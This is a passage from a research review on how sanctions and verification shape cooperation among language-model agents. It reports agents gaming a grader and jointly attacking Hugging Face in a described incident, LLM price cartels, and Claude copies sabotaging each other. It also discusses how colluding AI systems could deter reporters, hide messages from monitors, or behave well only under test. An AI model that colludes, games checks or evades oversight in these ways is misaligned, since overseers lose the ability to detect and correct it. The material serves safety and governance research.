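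Groups of mixed models offer a fairer comparison, because they could exchange messages both with and without an elected manager. Each group contained five of the six models. With a manager, all six groups cooperated in 99 to 100 percent of decisions. Without one, cooperation stayed at 99.5 percent in the group that left out Qwen but fell by 9 to 19.5 points in the other five. In the groups with both Qwen and Grok, these two drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. The manager does seem to matter in mixed groups, but each group played only two games without one.

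The researchers conclude that peers can contain one defector but not two. Consistent with this, a group of one Qwen agent and four Claude agents cooperated in 99.5 percent of decisions. But in the group that left out Grok, cooperation fell to 85.5 percent even though Qwen was also the only defector. If all the missing contributions were Qwen's, it gave nothing in almost three quarters of its rounds. Whether peers can discipline a defector may therefore depend on which models they are.

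In another set of games, one model managed four workers that ran on a different model. Qwen workers cooperated in 91 to 95 percent of decisions under managers from three other model families, and the results list no punishments or rewards in any of these games. The threat of punishment alone may have sustained cooperation, but talk may also explain it here too, because the agents could again talk and there was no version of these games without a manager.

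Elections did little to discipline the managers. The agents voted every five rounds, and incumbents lost none of 27 elections in single-model groups and 4 of 48 in mixed groups. Votes were spread over several candidates, so an incumbent could win without a majority. A salary of 5 tokens a round made the office worth competing for, and every model except GPT-4o then offered other agents private deals, such as rewards in return for votes. Only Claude and Qwen did so without the salary. Agents honoured only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace. Paying an enforcer is one remedy for second-order free riding, but the manager in this game received the salary whether or not it punished free riders.

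The experiment also varied who learned of a punishment. In the open version, all agents saw whom the manager punished and why. In the hidden version, only the target knew. In the anonymous version, the target saw only that it had lost tokens. The researchers measured how often an agent contributed much less or more than it had announced. For Claude, GPT-4o and Grok, the rate was zero with open punishment and between 2.0 and 4.3 percent with anonymous punishment. For Qwen, it was about 21 percent in both versions.

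Differences of a few points are weak evidence with so few games, but there is good reason to expect such an effect. Workers cannot see each other's contributions, so they can learn that someone broke a promise only if the punishment is public. Hiding the punishment removes this information as well as the warning to others.

### Why the results conflict

Punishment lowered contributions in Teo's simulations, kept them near the maximum in Avalon-M1, and added little to the effect of communication in the single-model groups that Seyedin and colleagues studied. These results conflict partly because some agents had less room to improve. A manager cannot raise Claude's cooperation rate above 100 percent, for example. The studies also measure cooperation differently. GPT-4o counts as fully cooperative in the manager experiment while giving half of its tokens, which would look like mediocre cooperation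 in the other studies.

Besides the swings in Avalon-M1, Teo found that models trained to follow instructions contributed more at the start than the same models without that training. Sanctions have less to correct in a model that already contributes by default, but that default may also make the model insensitive to sanctions.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this kind of sensitivity in a game without individual sanctions. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a fixed probability. This risk works like a penalty on the whole group, and the experimenters varied it from zero to certainty. Players can see all past contributions, and in most of the games the prompt states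 no goal.

With a risk below one half, the group does best if nobody contributes. At a risk of 10 percent, a player that gives nothing keeps 36 units on average, compared with 20 if everyone pays an equal share. Above one half, the group does best by just reaching the target. Yet four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk, and Grok 4.20 contributed far more. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and contributing could only lose them money. In an earlier experiment with people under the same rules, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90 percent, and none did at 10 percent.

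The researchers then added an opening to the prompt which said that only the agent's own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per agent:

| Model | No goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
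| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With a stated goal, Claude and Gemini responded to whether there was any risk, but hardly to its size. Only Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini already contributed in full at 10 percent, since a catastrophe leaves a player with nothing, but it can't explain contributions at zero risk. Ignorance of the payoffs can't fully explain the results either. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly identified the strategy with the higher payoff at each risk level, but without a stated goal their contributions stayed the same.

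If these models treat individual sanctions as they treat group penalties, doubling the penalty would not change Claude's or Gemini's behaviour but might change Luna's. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as Luna, also followed its payoffs closely in Malenfant's game. But a group penalty gives an agent a reason to contribute only if its contribution might decide whether the group is penalised, so the models might respond more to a fine on them alone.

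The prompts in the sanction experiments differ in whether they give the agents a goal. Seyedin and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own earnings, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and Teo stated no goal. A model told to care only about its earnings has reason both to contribute less and to avoid fines. Without such an instruction, it may follow a default such as giving half its tokens, which a sanction changes only if the model connects the sanction to how much it gave.

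Language-model agents also differ from people in whether they learn between rounds. In Teo's simulations, average contributions without punishment stayed flat or rose slightly over ten rounds at every model size, while people's fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Even the 32-billion-parameter model usually contributed as much as before when told it was the final round. If the models pick a level of play to suit the type of game and then keep to it, as Teo concludes, they would not learn from being punished.

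The evidence is mixed on whether models adapt during a game. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, contributions by o1-mini fell to zero over time, and later copies of Avalon-M1 also gave less as a game went on. Huynh and colleagues tested adaptation by having one model play with five programs that followed fixed rules. The models responded to their partners, but they played the exact best response in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 it was the equal share they usually contributed anyway. When their partners never contributed, Qwen3 and Grok still gave 11 to 12 units after the target had become impossible to reach, while Claude, Gemini and Luna had almost completely stopped contributing by then.

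Such differences can go unnoticed in groups of identical copies. Six Gemini agents reached the target in every game because each contributed exactly its share. With one Qwen3 agent in place of a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3 usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had not contributed extra. Groups of Claude agents, which tended to contribute slightly more than their share, made up for the same partner's shortfall. A sanction tested only among copies of one model may therefore look unnecessary or sufficient for reasons that no longer hold when agents from different developers share a project.

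### False reports and limited observation

Except for the workers in the manager experiment, agents in these studies mostly had an accurate record of what others did. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the record differs from what agents chose. Copies of one model play a repeated stag hunt, and in the main version the hunt succeeds only if at least three of the five agents join. An agent that joins gets 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while one that stays out always gets 2. The agents know these payoffs and choose one after another, and each sees a public report of the earlier choices along with a short justification.

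The simulator secretly assigns some agents to be corrupted and reverses their choices. If such an agent decides to join, the simulator keeps it out and reports that it stayed out. The same model then writes a justification for the reversed choice. The other agents therefore cannot see the original choice, and the agents only appear to have different objectives. The experiment includes no sanctions.

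With one corrupted agent out of five, the hunt succeeded in 97 percent of rounds. With four, it succeeded in 12 percent, although it would have succeeded in 78 percent of the same rounds if the simulator had carried out the agents' own choices. Most of the drop therefore came from the simulator reversing those choices. If all five agents choose to join and the simulator reverses three of them, only two remain and the hunt fails, even if the agents trust one another. The agents' willingness to join fell much more gradually. Liu and colleagues had no matching five-agent games without corruption, so they could not measure the full decline.

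If a group punished every agent whose report showed that it had stayed out, then when the simulator reverses the choices of three agents that chose to join, the group would punish exactly those three. This differs from the mistaken sanctions in the human experiments with noisy records, because the three agents really did fail to take part. Like Kolt's incompetent agents, they would not improve under a heavier sanction, and the group would do better to find out why their actions went wrong.

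In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how much agents could see of an accurate record of each other's actions. They ran ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, for 20 rounds. By default, each agent saw only its own past and an anonymous summary of the group's last result, so it could not see which other agents had complied. Adding a link let one agent see another's past actions, and the experimenters varied the number of links from zero to 90, the maximum possible. The agents had the same instructions and could not exchange messages or sanction anyone.

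In a linear public goods game, the group did best when agents could not see each other's actions. Agents tended to shift towards the behaviour they observed, so free riding spread when they saw more of it. In games where everyone gains by making the same choice, seeing more of each other's actions helped or made no difference.

The effect was harder to predict for a threshold public good, because seeing others' contributions could spread free riding but could also help a group coordinate to reach the threshold. Overall, welfare fell as agents saw more, as in the linear game. Who saw whom also mattered in both games. With 40 links, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, where free riding could take hold inside one cluster and stay there.

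These patterns come from one small model, with 12 runs per condition. The main comparison uses only six games, three in which observation seemed to help or do nothing and three in which it hurt. With two groups of three, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05, even if the groups separate perfectly, and this is the value Ilami and Heydari report.

If the pattern holds more widely, publishing a log of who did their share, without any sanction, could reduce cooperation by showing each agent how many others shirk. An alternative, based on the manager experiment, is to let only the enforcer see individual contributions and let the other agents see whom it punished. Adding peer punishment to a public log might not solve the problem, at least for this model. In Teo's simulations, the Qwen 2.5 model of the same size punished high contributors more than low ones.

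### The missing combination

No experiment in this section hides both objectives and compliance and then varies the sanction. The four studies with individual sanctions use copies of one model or give every agent the same instructions, so objectives differ only where the models differ. Only Seyedin and colleagues clearly hide compliance from some of the agents, and the manager in their experiment still sees it perfectly. In some games they told agents that the other players were human, AI or unknown, and in others they told them which model each agent ran on. Neither changed cooperation much, but it was already close to its maximum in most of these groups. Knowing an agent's model also does not reveal its private instructions.

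A test could use the project with ten agents and a threshold of seven. Each agent would receive a private cost in its prompt, and some could receive a secret instruction to make the project fail. The experimenters would set the chance of a sanction at 90 percent for agents that stay out and 10 percent for agents that take part. If no agent has the secret instruction, the theory predicts that 80 percent of self-interested agents will take part when the sanction is 0.78. If worse evidence changes the chances to 80 and 20 percent, the same sanction should bring participation down to about 72 percent. Agents that take part at the same rate in both cases, or at every size of sanction, would be following a habit like the equal shares that Huynh and colleagues observed.

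## Sanctions and unwanted cooperation between AI systems

Sanctions can also support cooperation that people would rather prevent. If several AI systems could gain by colluding against their users or developers, they might treat any system that refuses to take part or tells a human as a defector and punish it. That system may be the humans' best chance of discovering the collusion.

### Would systems with different goals ally?

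Some proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on the systems not trusting each other. Suppose developers have several systems that may be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals humans don't share. Any two of these systems probably also differ in their goals. The developers could therefore have the systems check each other's work, and reward any system that exposes another.

Critics of this idea reply that allies don't need to share goals. Rival colonial powers have agreed to divide up land at the expense of the people living on it. AI systems would only need to be able to negotiate a deal that gives each of them more than humans offer. They might negotiate with each other far more often than a supervisor could with any of them, so they could counter a human offer with a better one before the supervisor learned of their offer. They might hide messages in ordinary text or inspect each other's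 code. Systems that reason alike might not need to communicate, since each could predict the others' choices from its own.

The case against such alliances starts from hidden types. One of the systems may be loyal to humans, and a system looking for allies can't tell which. It also can't threaten one for refusing to join without revealing that there is something to join. To the colluders, a loyal system is a dangerous opposed type because a single report from it could end the conspiracy, whereas the ten-agent project could succeed with three agents missing.

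This argument is weaker when the systems' types are more closely correlated. If each system independently has a 1 percent chance of being loyal, a group of ten includes at least one loyal system about 10 percent of the time, and a group of a hundred does about 63 percent of the time. But if all hundred are copies with the same objective, the chance stays at 1 percent, and a disloyal copy can infer that the others are disloyal too. Developers who want their systems to distrust each other should therefore avoid using copies of one model.

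AI agents have both fought and colluded in experiments. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an Anthropic test in which copies of Claude shared a codebase but were told to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to shut each other down, in some cases with self-replicating malware. Because their tasks were incompatible, the test doesn't show what they would have done if they could all have gained by colluding. In a business simulation, Claude formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out.

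### Threats against members who report

Suppose ten self-interested systems collude. Each gains 10 if the collusion stays secret and loses 30 if the overseers discover it, which happens 20 percent of the time even if nobody reports. Staying silent is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The first system to report gets immunity but gives up its gain, so reporting is worth 0. A system that is sure the others will stay silent therefore stays silent too.

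If there is a probability r that one of the others reports, silence is worth

2(1 − r) − 30r = 2 − 32r

This is negative once r exceeds 6.25 percent. If each of the other nine members has a 1 percent chance of being loyal, and loyal systems always report, r is 8.6 percent. Every self-interested member would then report, even though there is a 90 percent chance that no member is loyal. This assumes that a system that reports at once is always first.

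If the colluders can impose a sanction s on whoever reports, the payoff from reporting is −s. Members then stay silent as long as r is below (2 + s)/32. A sanction of 10 raises this limit on r from 6.25 to 37.5 percent. In a group of a hundred, r is 63 percent, so the sanction must exceed 18 to keep members silent.

Such a threat can deter self-interested members who would otherwise report because they fear someone else will. But a system whose loyalty outweighs the sanction still reports, so the group of a hundred still fails at least 63 percent of the time. The threat also doesn't make the conspiracy worth joining, since at r = 8.6 percent a silent member expects to lose 0.8 compared with staying out. The colluders would have to punish refusal as well, and each system they approached could report them.

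Carrying out the threat is harder still. Overseers who receive a report may shut down or separate the colluders before any of them can retaliate. Retaliating wouldn't restore the conspiracy, so a self-interested colluder has little reason to do it. If overseers keep the source of a report secret, the colluders don't know whom to punish.

### Price collusion between language models

Sellers that collude on prices can punish each other more easily, by going back to competing, as in Green and Porter's cartel. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version of this threat, in which both sellers charge the competitive price forever once one undercuts the other.

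For example, suppose each seller earns 10 per period when they collude and 6 when they compete, and a seller that undercuts the other earns 15 for one period. Undercutting gains 5 now and loses 4 in every later period. If a seller values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, it keeps its price high when

4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5

which requires δ to be at least 0.56. A less patient seller undercuts its rival despite the threat. If the rival would notice the cut only half of the time, the required δ rises to 0.71. Differences in patience and in access to price data should therefore both weaken collusion.

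Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. In each period the agents set prices and saw their own sales and profit, but didn't know how demand depended on prices. The experimenters varied the agents' patience by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter horizons, and varied their information by limiting access to competitors' past prices.

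| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| Patient language model and a fixed Q-learning agent | 2% |
| Patient language model and an adapting Q-learning agent | 8% |
| Patient agents with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
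| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Q-learning agents, which learn the value of each action by trial and error, didn't settle into collusion with the language models within 1,000 periods. Differences in goals, information and type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size had little effect. The larger model led by setting a high price and the smaller one followed, though they took longer to settle. Adding a third seller raised prices further, but sustained collusion never emerged with five sellers.

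These results partly support doubts about alliances between systems with different objectives. Prices stayed 10 percent above the competitive level even when one agent was impatient, so a difference in patience weakened collusion without ending it. A difference in patience is also mild compared with loyalty to another party, since both sellers still wanted profit and neither wanted the other to fail.

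It is less clear whether fear of retaliation held prices up. In their written reasons, the patient agents stressed avoiding destructive price wars. When a patient agent was paired with an impatient one, the reasoning suggested that the patient agent had less incentive to cooperate because its rival couldn't credibly commit to future punishment. This fits the model, but Keppo and colleagues say their experiments don't identify the mechanism behind the agents' choices.

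### Sanctions from outside and rewards for reporting

Outside authorities can act on the same incentives. Idowu and colleagues describe leniency programmes, in which the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment while the others face heavy penalties. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest the same rule for AI agents. The first agent to break with a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would keep its rewards, and agents that reported later would earn less.

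In the example with ten systems, immunity makes reporting attractive. If a system that reported also lost 30, it would never gain by reporting, however likely it thought another was to report. A reward of 5 on top of immunity would make reporting better even for a system that was sure the others would stay silent. But a large reward also encourages false reports, and an agent could even start a conspiracy just to report it.

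Idowu and colleagues also propose placing dedicated whistleblower agents among the others. In the example, even a 7 percent chance that the group contains a hidden whistleblower is enough to make self-interested members report, provided the colluders can't punish them for it.

Another approach is to make it harder for colluders to punish each other. In an open auction where bids rise in steps, a cartel can see a member defect and retaliate immediately. Sealed bids let a member undercut the cartel without immediate detection. Restricting detailed price data has a similar effect, as the 7 percent figure in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues suggests. This is the opposite of the earlier advice on public logs, because a record that helps agents sanction free riders can also help a cartel find its defectors.

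Penalties also require an authority to decide who is responsible, which Idowu and colleagues call the attribution problem. Investigators of a human cartel can trace decisions to individuals, but it's extremely hard to tell which part of an AI system's training produced collusive behaviour, or whether the system meant to coordinate or simply learned that high prices were profitable. In the pair of unequal models, the larger one set the high price, but the price would not have lasted if the smaller one had undercut it. Penalising only the larger model would leave the smaller one free to collude with someone else, but penalising both could punish an agent that was merely matching the market. Idowu and colleagues also warn that overly broad penalties may discourage useful cooperation. Leniency can help with attribution, because the reporting agent supplies logs that an outsider might not otherwise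 have.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) combine such measures in a "governance graph", which specifies who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. They aim to make compliance an agent's best choice even if its goals have drifted from its developer's. As with a uniform sanction, the authority doesn't need to know each agent's type, but it needs evidence of what each agent did.

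*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reports a related experiment in which public rules enforced while the agents were running suppressed collusion, whereas prohibitions in the prompt didn't. However, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so prompts may sometimes work. On enforcement, Anderson warns that if collusion earns a high reward, adding a monitor gives models a reason to collude more subtly or to hide their behaviour from it.

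### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale against their developer's wishes. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

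Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon found how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated grader would also check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check their methods, so the attack gained them nothing.

Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack grew, more than 90 percent joined. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. An agent could have several motives:

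| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list does not include fear of punishment, and the main findings don't mention any penalty for staying out. One agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, and Wijk and colleagues describe no retaliation against it. Agents set up rules for shared work, such as calls to hold or veto an action, and sometimes broke them. When one agent found its work overwritten, it complained and planned to restore it. Punishing a particular agent would have been difficult because anyone could post under any name for most of the period.

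The agents pressured each other. Some experiments required a volunteer to risk failing its own task to gain information for the rest. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for others that had little computing budget left or believed their own score was already lost. When one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, a recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result could help hundreds, and asked it to "please honor commit". The agent appears to have run the experiment, citing fairness among its reasons.

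This resembles the pressure in the social custom model, but the recruiter's message contained no threat of lost standing. In terms of the cutoff rule, the recruiters mostly got cooperation by choosing agents that gave up little by cooperating. The agents also helped each other more than the theory of free riding predicts. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign that agents tried to free ride, and many agents shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves.

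No agent alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it, and they dropped the idea because they didn't see it as their task or knew of no way to do it. Some raised concerns on the message board instead. This weakens the argument that a loyal member would expose a conspiracy. The agent that refused to join did nothing to stop the others, and a reward for reporting can't help if agents don't know where to report.

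A selection effect may also have kept loyal agents away from the board. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Even if most of the tens of thousands of agents would have refused to join, few of those would have learned that it existed. The share of loyal agents in the whole population may therefore be a poor guide to the chance of finding one among the conspirators.

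The incident is a poor test of alliances between systems with different objectives. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had different tasks, but a general way to deceive the grader would have helped them all. OpenAI believes that teaching agents to work under a coordinating agent contributed to their behaviour, so they may also have learned to defer to each other in training. The models were also running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

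The evidence also has limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report, and they couldn't run the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models involved and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. It could have missed threats among the more than 70,000 messages and files, or described them too charitably.

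### Beliefs and discoveries as an explanation

Graber explains the mass participation without appealing to sanctions. He uses a mean-field game, a model in which each of many small players responds to the state of the whole group rather than to particular individuals. The public good in this model is a general method of deceiving the grader.

Each agent decides whether to attack. Let β be the probability it assigns to the grader checking how it got its answer. Let u measure how quickly it expects an attack to let it alter its own record, k the weight it gives to finding a method for everyone, and h the danger it sees of being shut down for attacking. An agent has a reason to attack when

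β(u + k) > (1 − β)h

If the grader checks, the agent can pass only by altering the record. The agent would pass anyway without a check, so attacking would only add a risk of failing. The agent therefore does better by attacking when β exceeds h/(h + u + k).

Suppose h is 0.3 and u and k are both 0.1. An agent attacks only if it thinks a check is more than 60 percent likely. If someone posts a discovery that raises u to 0.5, that threshold falls to 33 percent. If the agents' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the share willing to attack rises from 40 to 67 percent, although no agent has pressured another.

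Graber concludes that differing beliefs and a series of public discoveries produced this surge. It resembles the tipping point in the union model, where each new member makes others more eager to join. In Graber's basic model, however, each additional attacker gives the others more reason to wait, because it brings the shared method closer.

The danger of being shut down acts as an outside sanction in this model. Doubling h to 0.6 after the discovery raises the threshold from 33 to 50 percent, so half of the agents would still attack. Graber prefers to make the records impossible to alter, which reduces both u and k to zero and raises the threshold to 100 percent. No agent then attacks unless it is certain that the grader checks. This works for any agents that see some danger in attacking.

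The model fits the incident only after several changes. The first version predicted roughly how many agents would join and when the surge would come, but it missed the preceding period of about 30 hours when a steady minority attacked. To account for features like this, Graber added differing beliefs and the actual times of the discoveries. Since he chose these additions using the same incident, the model's fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about a new incident would be.

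The model also leaves out the dozen or so agents that made the discoveries and directed much of the work. One of them sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Because agents in the model respond only to the group as a whole, it can't show whether recruiters or coordinators pressured particular agents to join. Graber suggests comparing agents that arrived at the same time and had similar budgets, to see whether those given assignments by a coordinator attacked earlier or more often. The published data don't show which agents received assignments, so nobody outside OpenAI and the investigating team can make that comparison yet.

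## Making objectives or compliance verifiable

AI agents may be able to prove things about themselves that people cannot. An owner can publish an agent's code, record its computations or let others test it. This evidence could establish an agent's type, its compliance or, before anyone has acted, the rule it will use to decide whether to comply.

If the ten agents in the project with a threshold of seven can prove their private costs, the group can name the seven with the lowest costs. The project fails if any of these seven drops out, and no cost exceeds the benefit of 1, so all seven join without a sanction. The average payoff is about 0.75 per agent, compared with 0.65 when the group names seven agents without knowing their costs.

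Most agents would also have a reason to supply the proof. An agent with a cost of 0.95 proves it to stay off the list. The group then infers that the silent agents have lower costs, so the one with the highest cost among them has a reason to prove its cost too. This continues until only the agent with the lowest cost is silent. The argument goes back to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981.

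In the linear game, an agent earns more by keeping its tokens, whatever the other agents' types are, so proof of costs would not be enough. The agents need assurance about what the others will do.

### Programs that read each other

In a commitment game, each agent chooses a program to act for it, and every program can read the others before acting. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz showed that such programs can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In the four-agent game, each agent could submit a program that contributes its 20 tokens if the other three programs are identical to it, and otherwise keeps them. If all four do, each earns 32. If one agent instead submits a program that keeps its tokens, the other three programs keep theirs too, so that agent earns 20 instead of a free rider's usual 44. The four identical programs form a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium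 in which the agents choose programs instead of actions.

Refusing to cooperate is itself a sanction, but it requires no evidence of past conduct because the programs detect a defector before it acts. It also avoids second-order free riding, since a program that sanctions a defector by withholding its contribution saves its owner tokens.

Requiring identical programs is impractical, because a single renamed variable would end cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies programs that instead look for proofs about each other. One of them, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs proof about the other first. It can be proved that if a proof of their cooperation exists,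 they will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, this is enough to guarantee that such a proof exists.

Another solution, by Caspar Oesterheld, is a program that usually simulates its counterpart and copies its action. With a small probability it cooperates without running the simulation, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

Like any threat to stop cooperating, these programs don't work on an opposed agent. The other agents would need a separate sanction, such as a fine, or programs that carry on without the opposed agent.

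### Disclosure on condition

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds private types to these games. An agent can withhold its type but cannot fake it. Each program has one rule for deciding which agents learn its owner's type and another for choosing an action, and both rules can depend on the other programs.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

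- It is feasible, meaning that some joint plan produces it. The plan may depend on everyone's types and on a shared random signal.
- Every type of every agent expects at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst to it. In doing so, the others may share their types among themselves but hide them from that agent.

Every efficient outcome that meets the second condition is therefore attainable. A 2013 theorem by Françoise Forges covers agents that cannot prove their types and requires a third condition, that no type gains by posing as another. The two companies considering a joint screening service could not meet that condition. Each company values the service at 3 or −2 with equal probability, and the service should go ahead unless both values are −2.

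Suppose a company can prove its value by opening its purchase records to another company, but the records also list its suppliers, and the other company could use the list to take business worth 2 from it.

1. With no disclosure and no payments, a company with value −2 refuses. The service goes ahead in one case out of four, when it should in three.
2. Unconditional disclosure doesn't solve this. A company with value −2 could prove that it needs compensation, but even a payment of 2.5 would leave it only 0.5 better off from the service, and it would lose 2 through the supplier list.
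3. Now let each company submit a program that opens its records only to an identical program. If the values differ, the company with value 3 pays the other 2.5, and neither program uses the supplier list. A company with value −2 expects ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, and one with value 3 expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.75.
4. A company that submits a different program sees no records and gets no service, so it earns 0. Neither type gains by doing this.

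d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme needed a sanction to keep a company with value −2 from leaving. Here the threat of no deal is enough, because a company with value 3 no longer has to be paid to be honest. DiGiovanni and Clifton's own example is a country that could avoid a war by proving its military strength, but only by admitting inspectors who would also discover its weak point.

The theorem assumes that agents can read each other's programs, that the programs bind them, and that everyone starts from the same beliefs about the distribution of types. The agents also have to settle on one of many possible equilibria. A longer version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), calls this an idealised standard that no institution or AI system of the time could meet.

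It also describes programs that don't have to be identical. Like Oesterheld's, they simulate each other and cooperate outright with a small probability ε, which makes them slightly exploitable. An agent that deviates can gain at most a fraction 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 of the highest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent if ε is 0.01.

### Partial transparency and collusion

Agents will more often have partial information about each other, such as test results or the name of the underlying model. Duclaux and colleagues consider two players who can each change what their program does without changing what the other observes. They prove that, leaving aside randomised choices, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, so neither player cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. Sanctions fail in the same way when they are based on uninformative evidence.

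The result also applies to testing. A program that can tell a test from real use can cooperate in the test and defect afterwards, so tests deter defection only if they look like real use.

The paper also shows that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Because the two programs differ only in having cooperation and defection swapped, they must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. A program that cooperates unless it finds proof of defection can therefore be exploited even when it can read the other program's code.

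Duclaux and colleagues studied intermediate levels of transparency by simulating a prisoner's dilemma with eight programs. Each program received a signal about its opponent and cooperated if it was confident enough that it would cooperate with that opponent under full information. Programs that earned more became more common. When the signal reflected behaviour and programs required 80 percent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48 percent, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. When programs required 50 percent confidence, the threshold was 14 percent.

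The sharp threshold was found for eight simple programs and is not a theorem. It also depends on what the researchers assume about two pairings whose outcome rests on an open problem in logic. Under the other assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in this game to model collusion, for example between an AI system and another that is supposed to check its work. Transparency helps unwanted cooperation the same way it helps wanted cooperation, by letting each side verify that the other will do its part. Proof of types would also solve the conspirators' main problem, that any system they approach might be loyal to humans. With conditional disclosure, a system could reveal a plot only to programs that would join it, so a loyal system it approached would not learn of the plot.

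Developers may therefore want to let an overseer read agents' code but keep it hidden from other agents. Agents would then also be unable to use such programs for projects that people want, so those projects would have to rely more on sanctions by the overseer.

### Testing quality instead of asking

Some hidden facts can be checked without reading any code. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that pool data to train a shared model. Each agent's data quality is private, collecting data takes resources, and any agent can train a model alone. If quality were public, the best arrangement would admit everyone but take data only from the agents with the best data. Among those agents, the ones that gain less from the shared model would contribute less.

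If the coordinator asks agents to report their own data quality, contributors claim the best possible quality to get a smaller quota. Capitaine and colleagues prove that, in every equilibrium without randomised choices, the resulting coalition is either empty or contains only the agent with the worst data. They call this unravelling.

A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose five agents would get error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent alone, and a pooled model's error is its members' average minus 0.4 percentage points. With all five agents, the pooled error is 2.6 percent, so the two best agents do better alone and leave. The pooled error for the other three is then 3.6 percent, so the third agent leaves. The last two would have a pooled error of 4.1 percent, so the fourth leaves.

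To remedy this, the coordinator tests a small sample from every agent that joins, estimates the quality of the agent's data and sets its quota from the estimate, allowing for error in the agent's favour. Lying no longer helps, because the quota doesn't depend on what the agent claims. Full participation is then an equilibrium with high probability, without payments or penalties.

The result assumes that the test sample comes from the same source as the rest of the agent's data. An agent could cheat by saving its best data for the test, much like a program that detects when it is being tested. The coordinator also needs some data of the kind the model will be used on. Capitaine and colleagues leave open whether several agents could gain by leaving together.

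### Sorting agents by who joins

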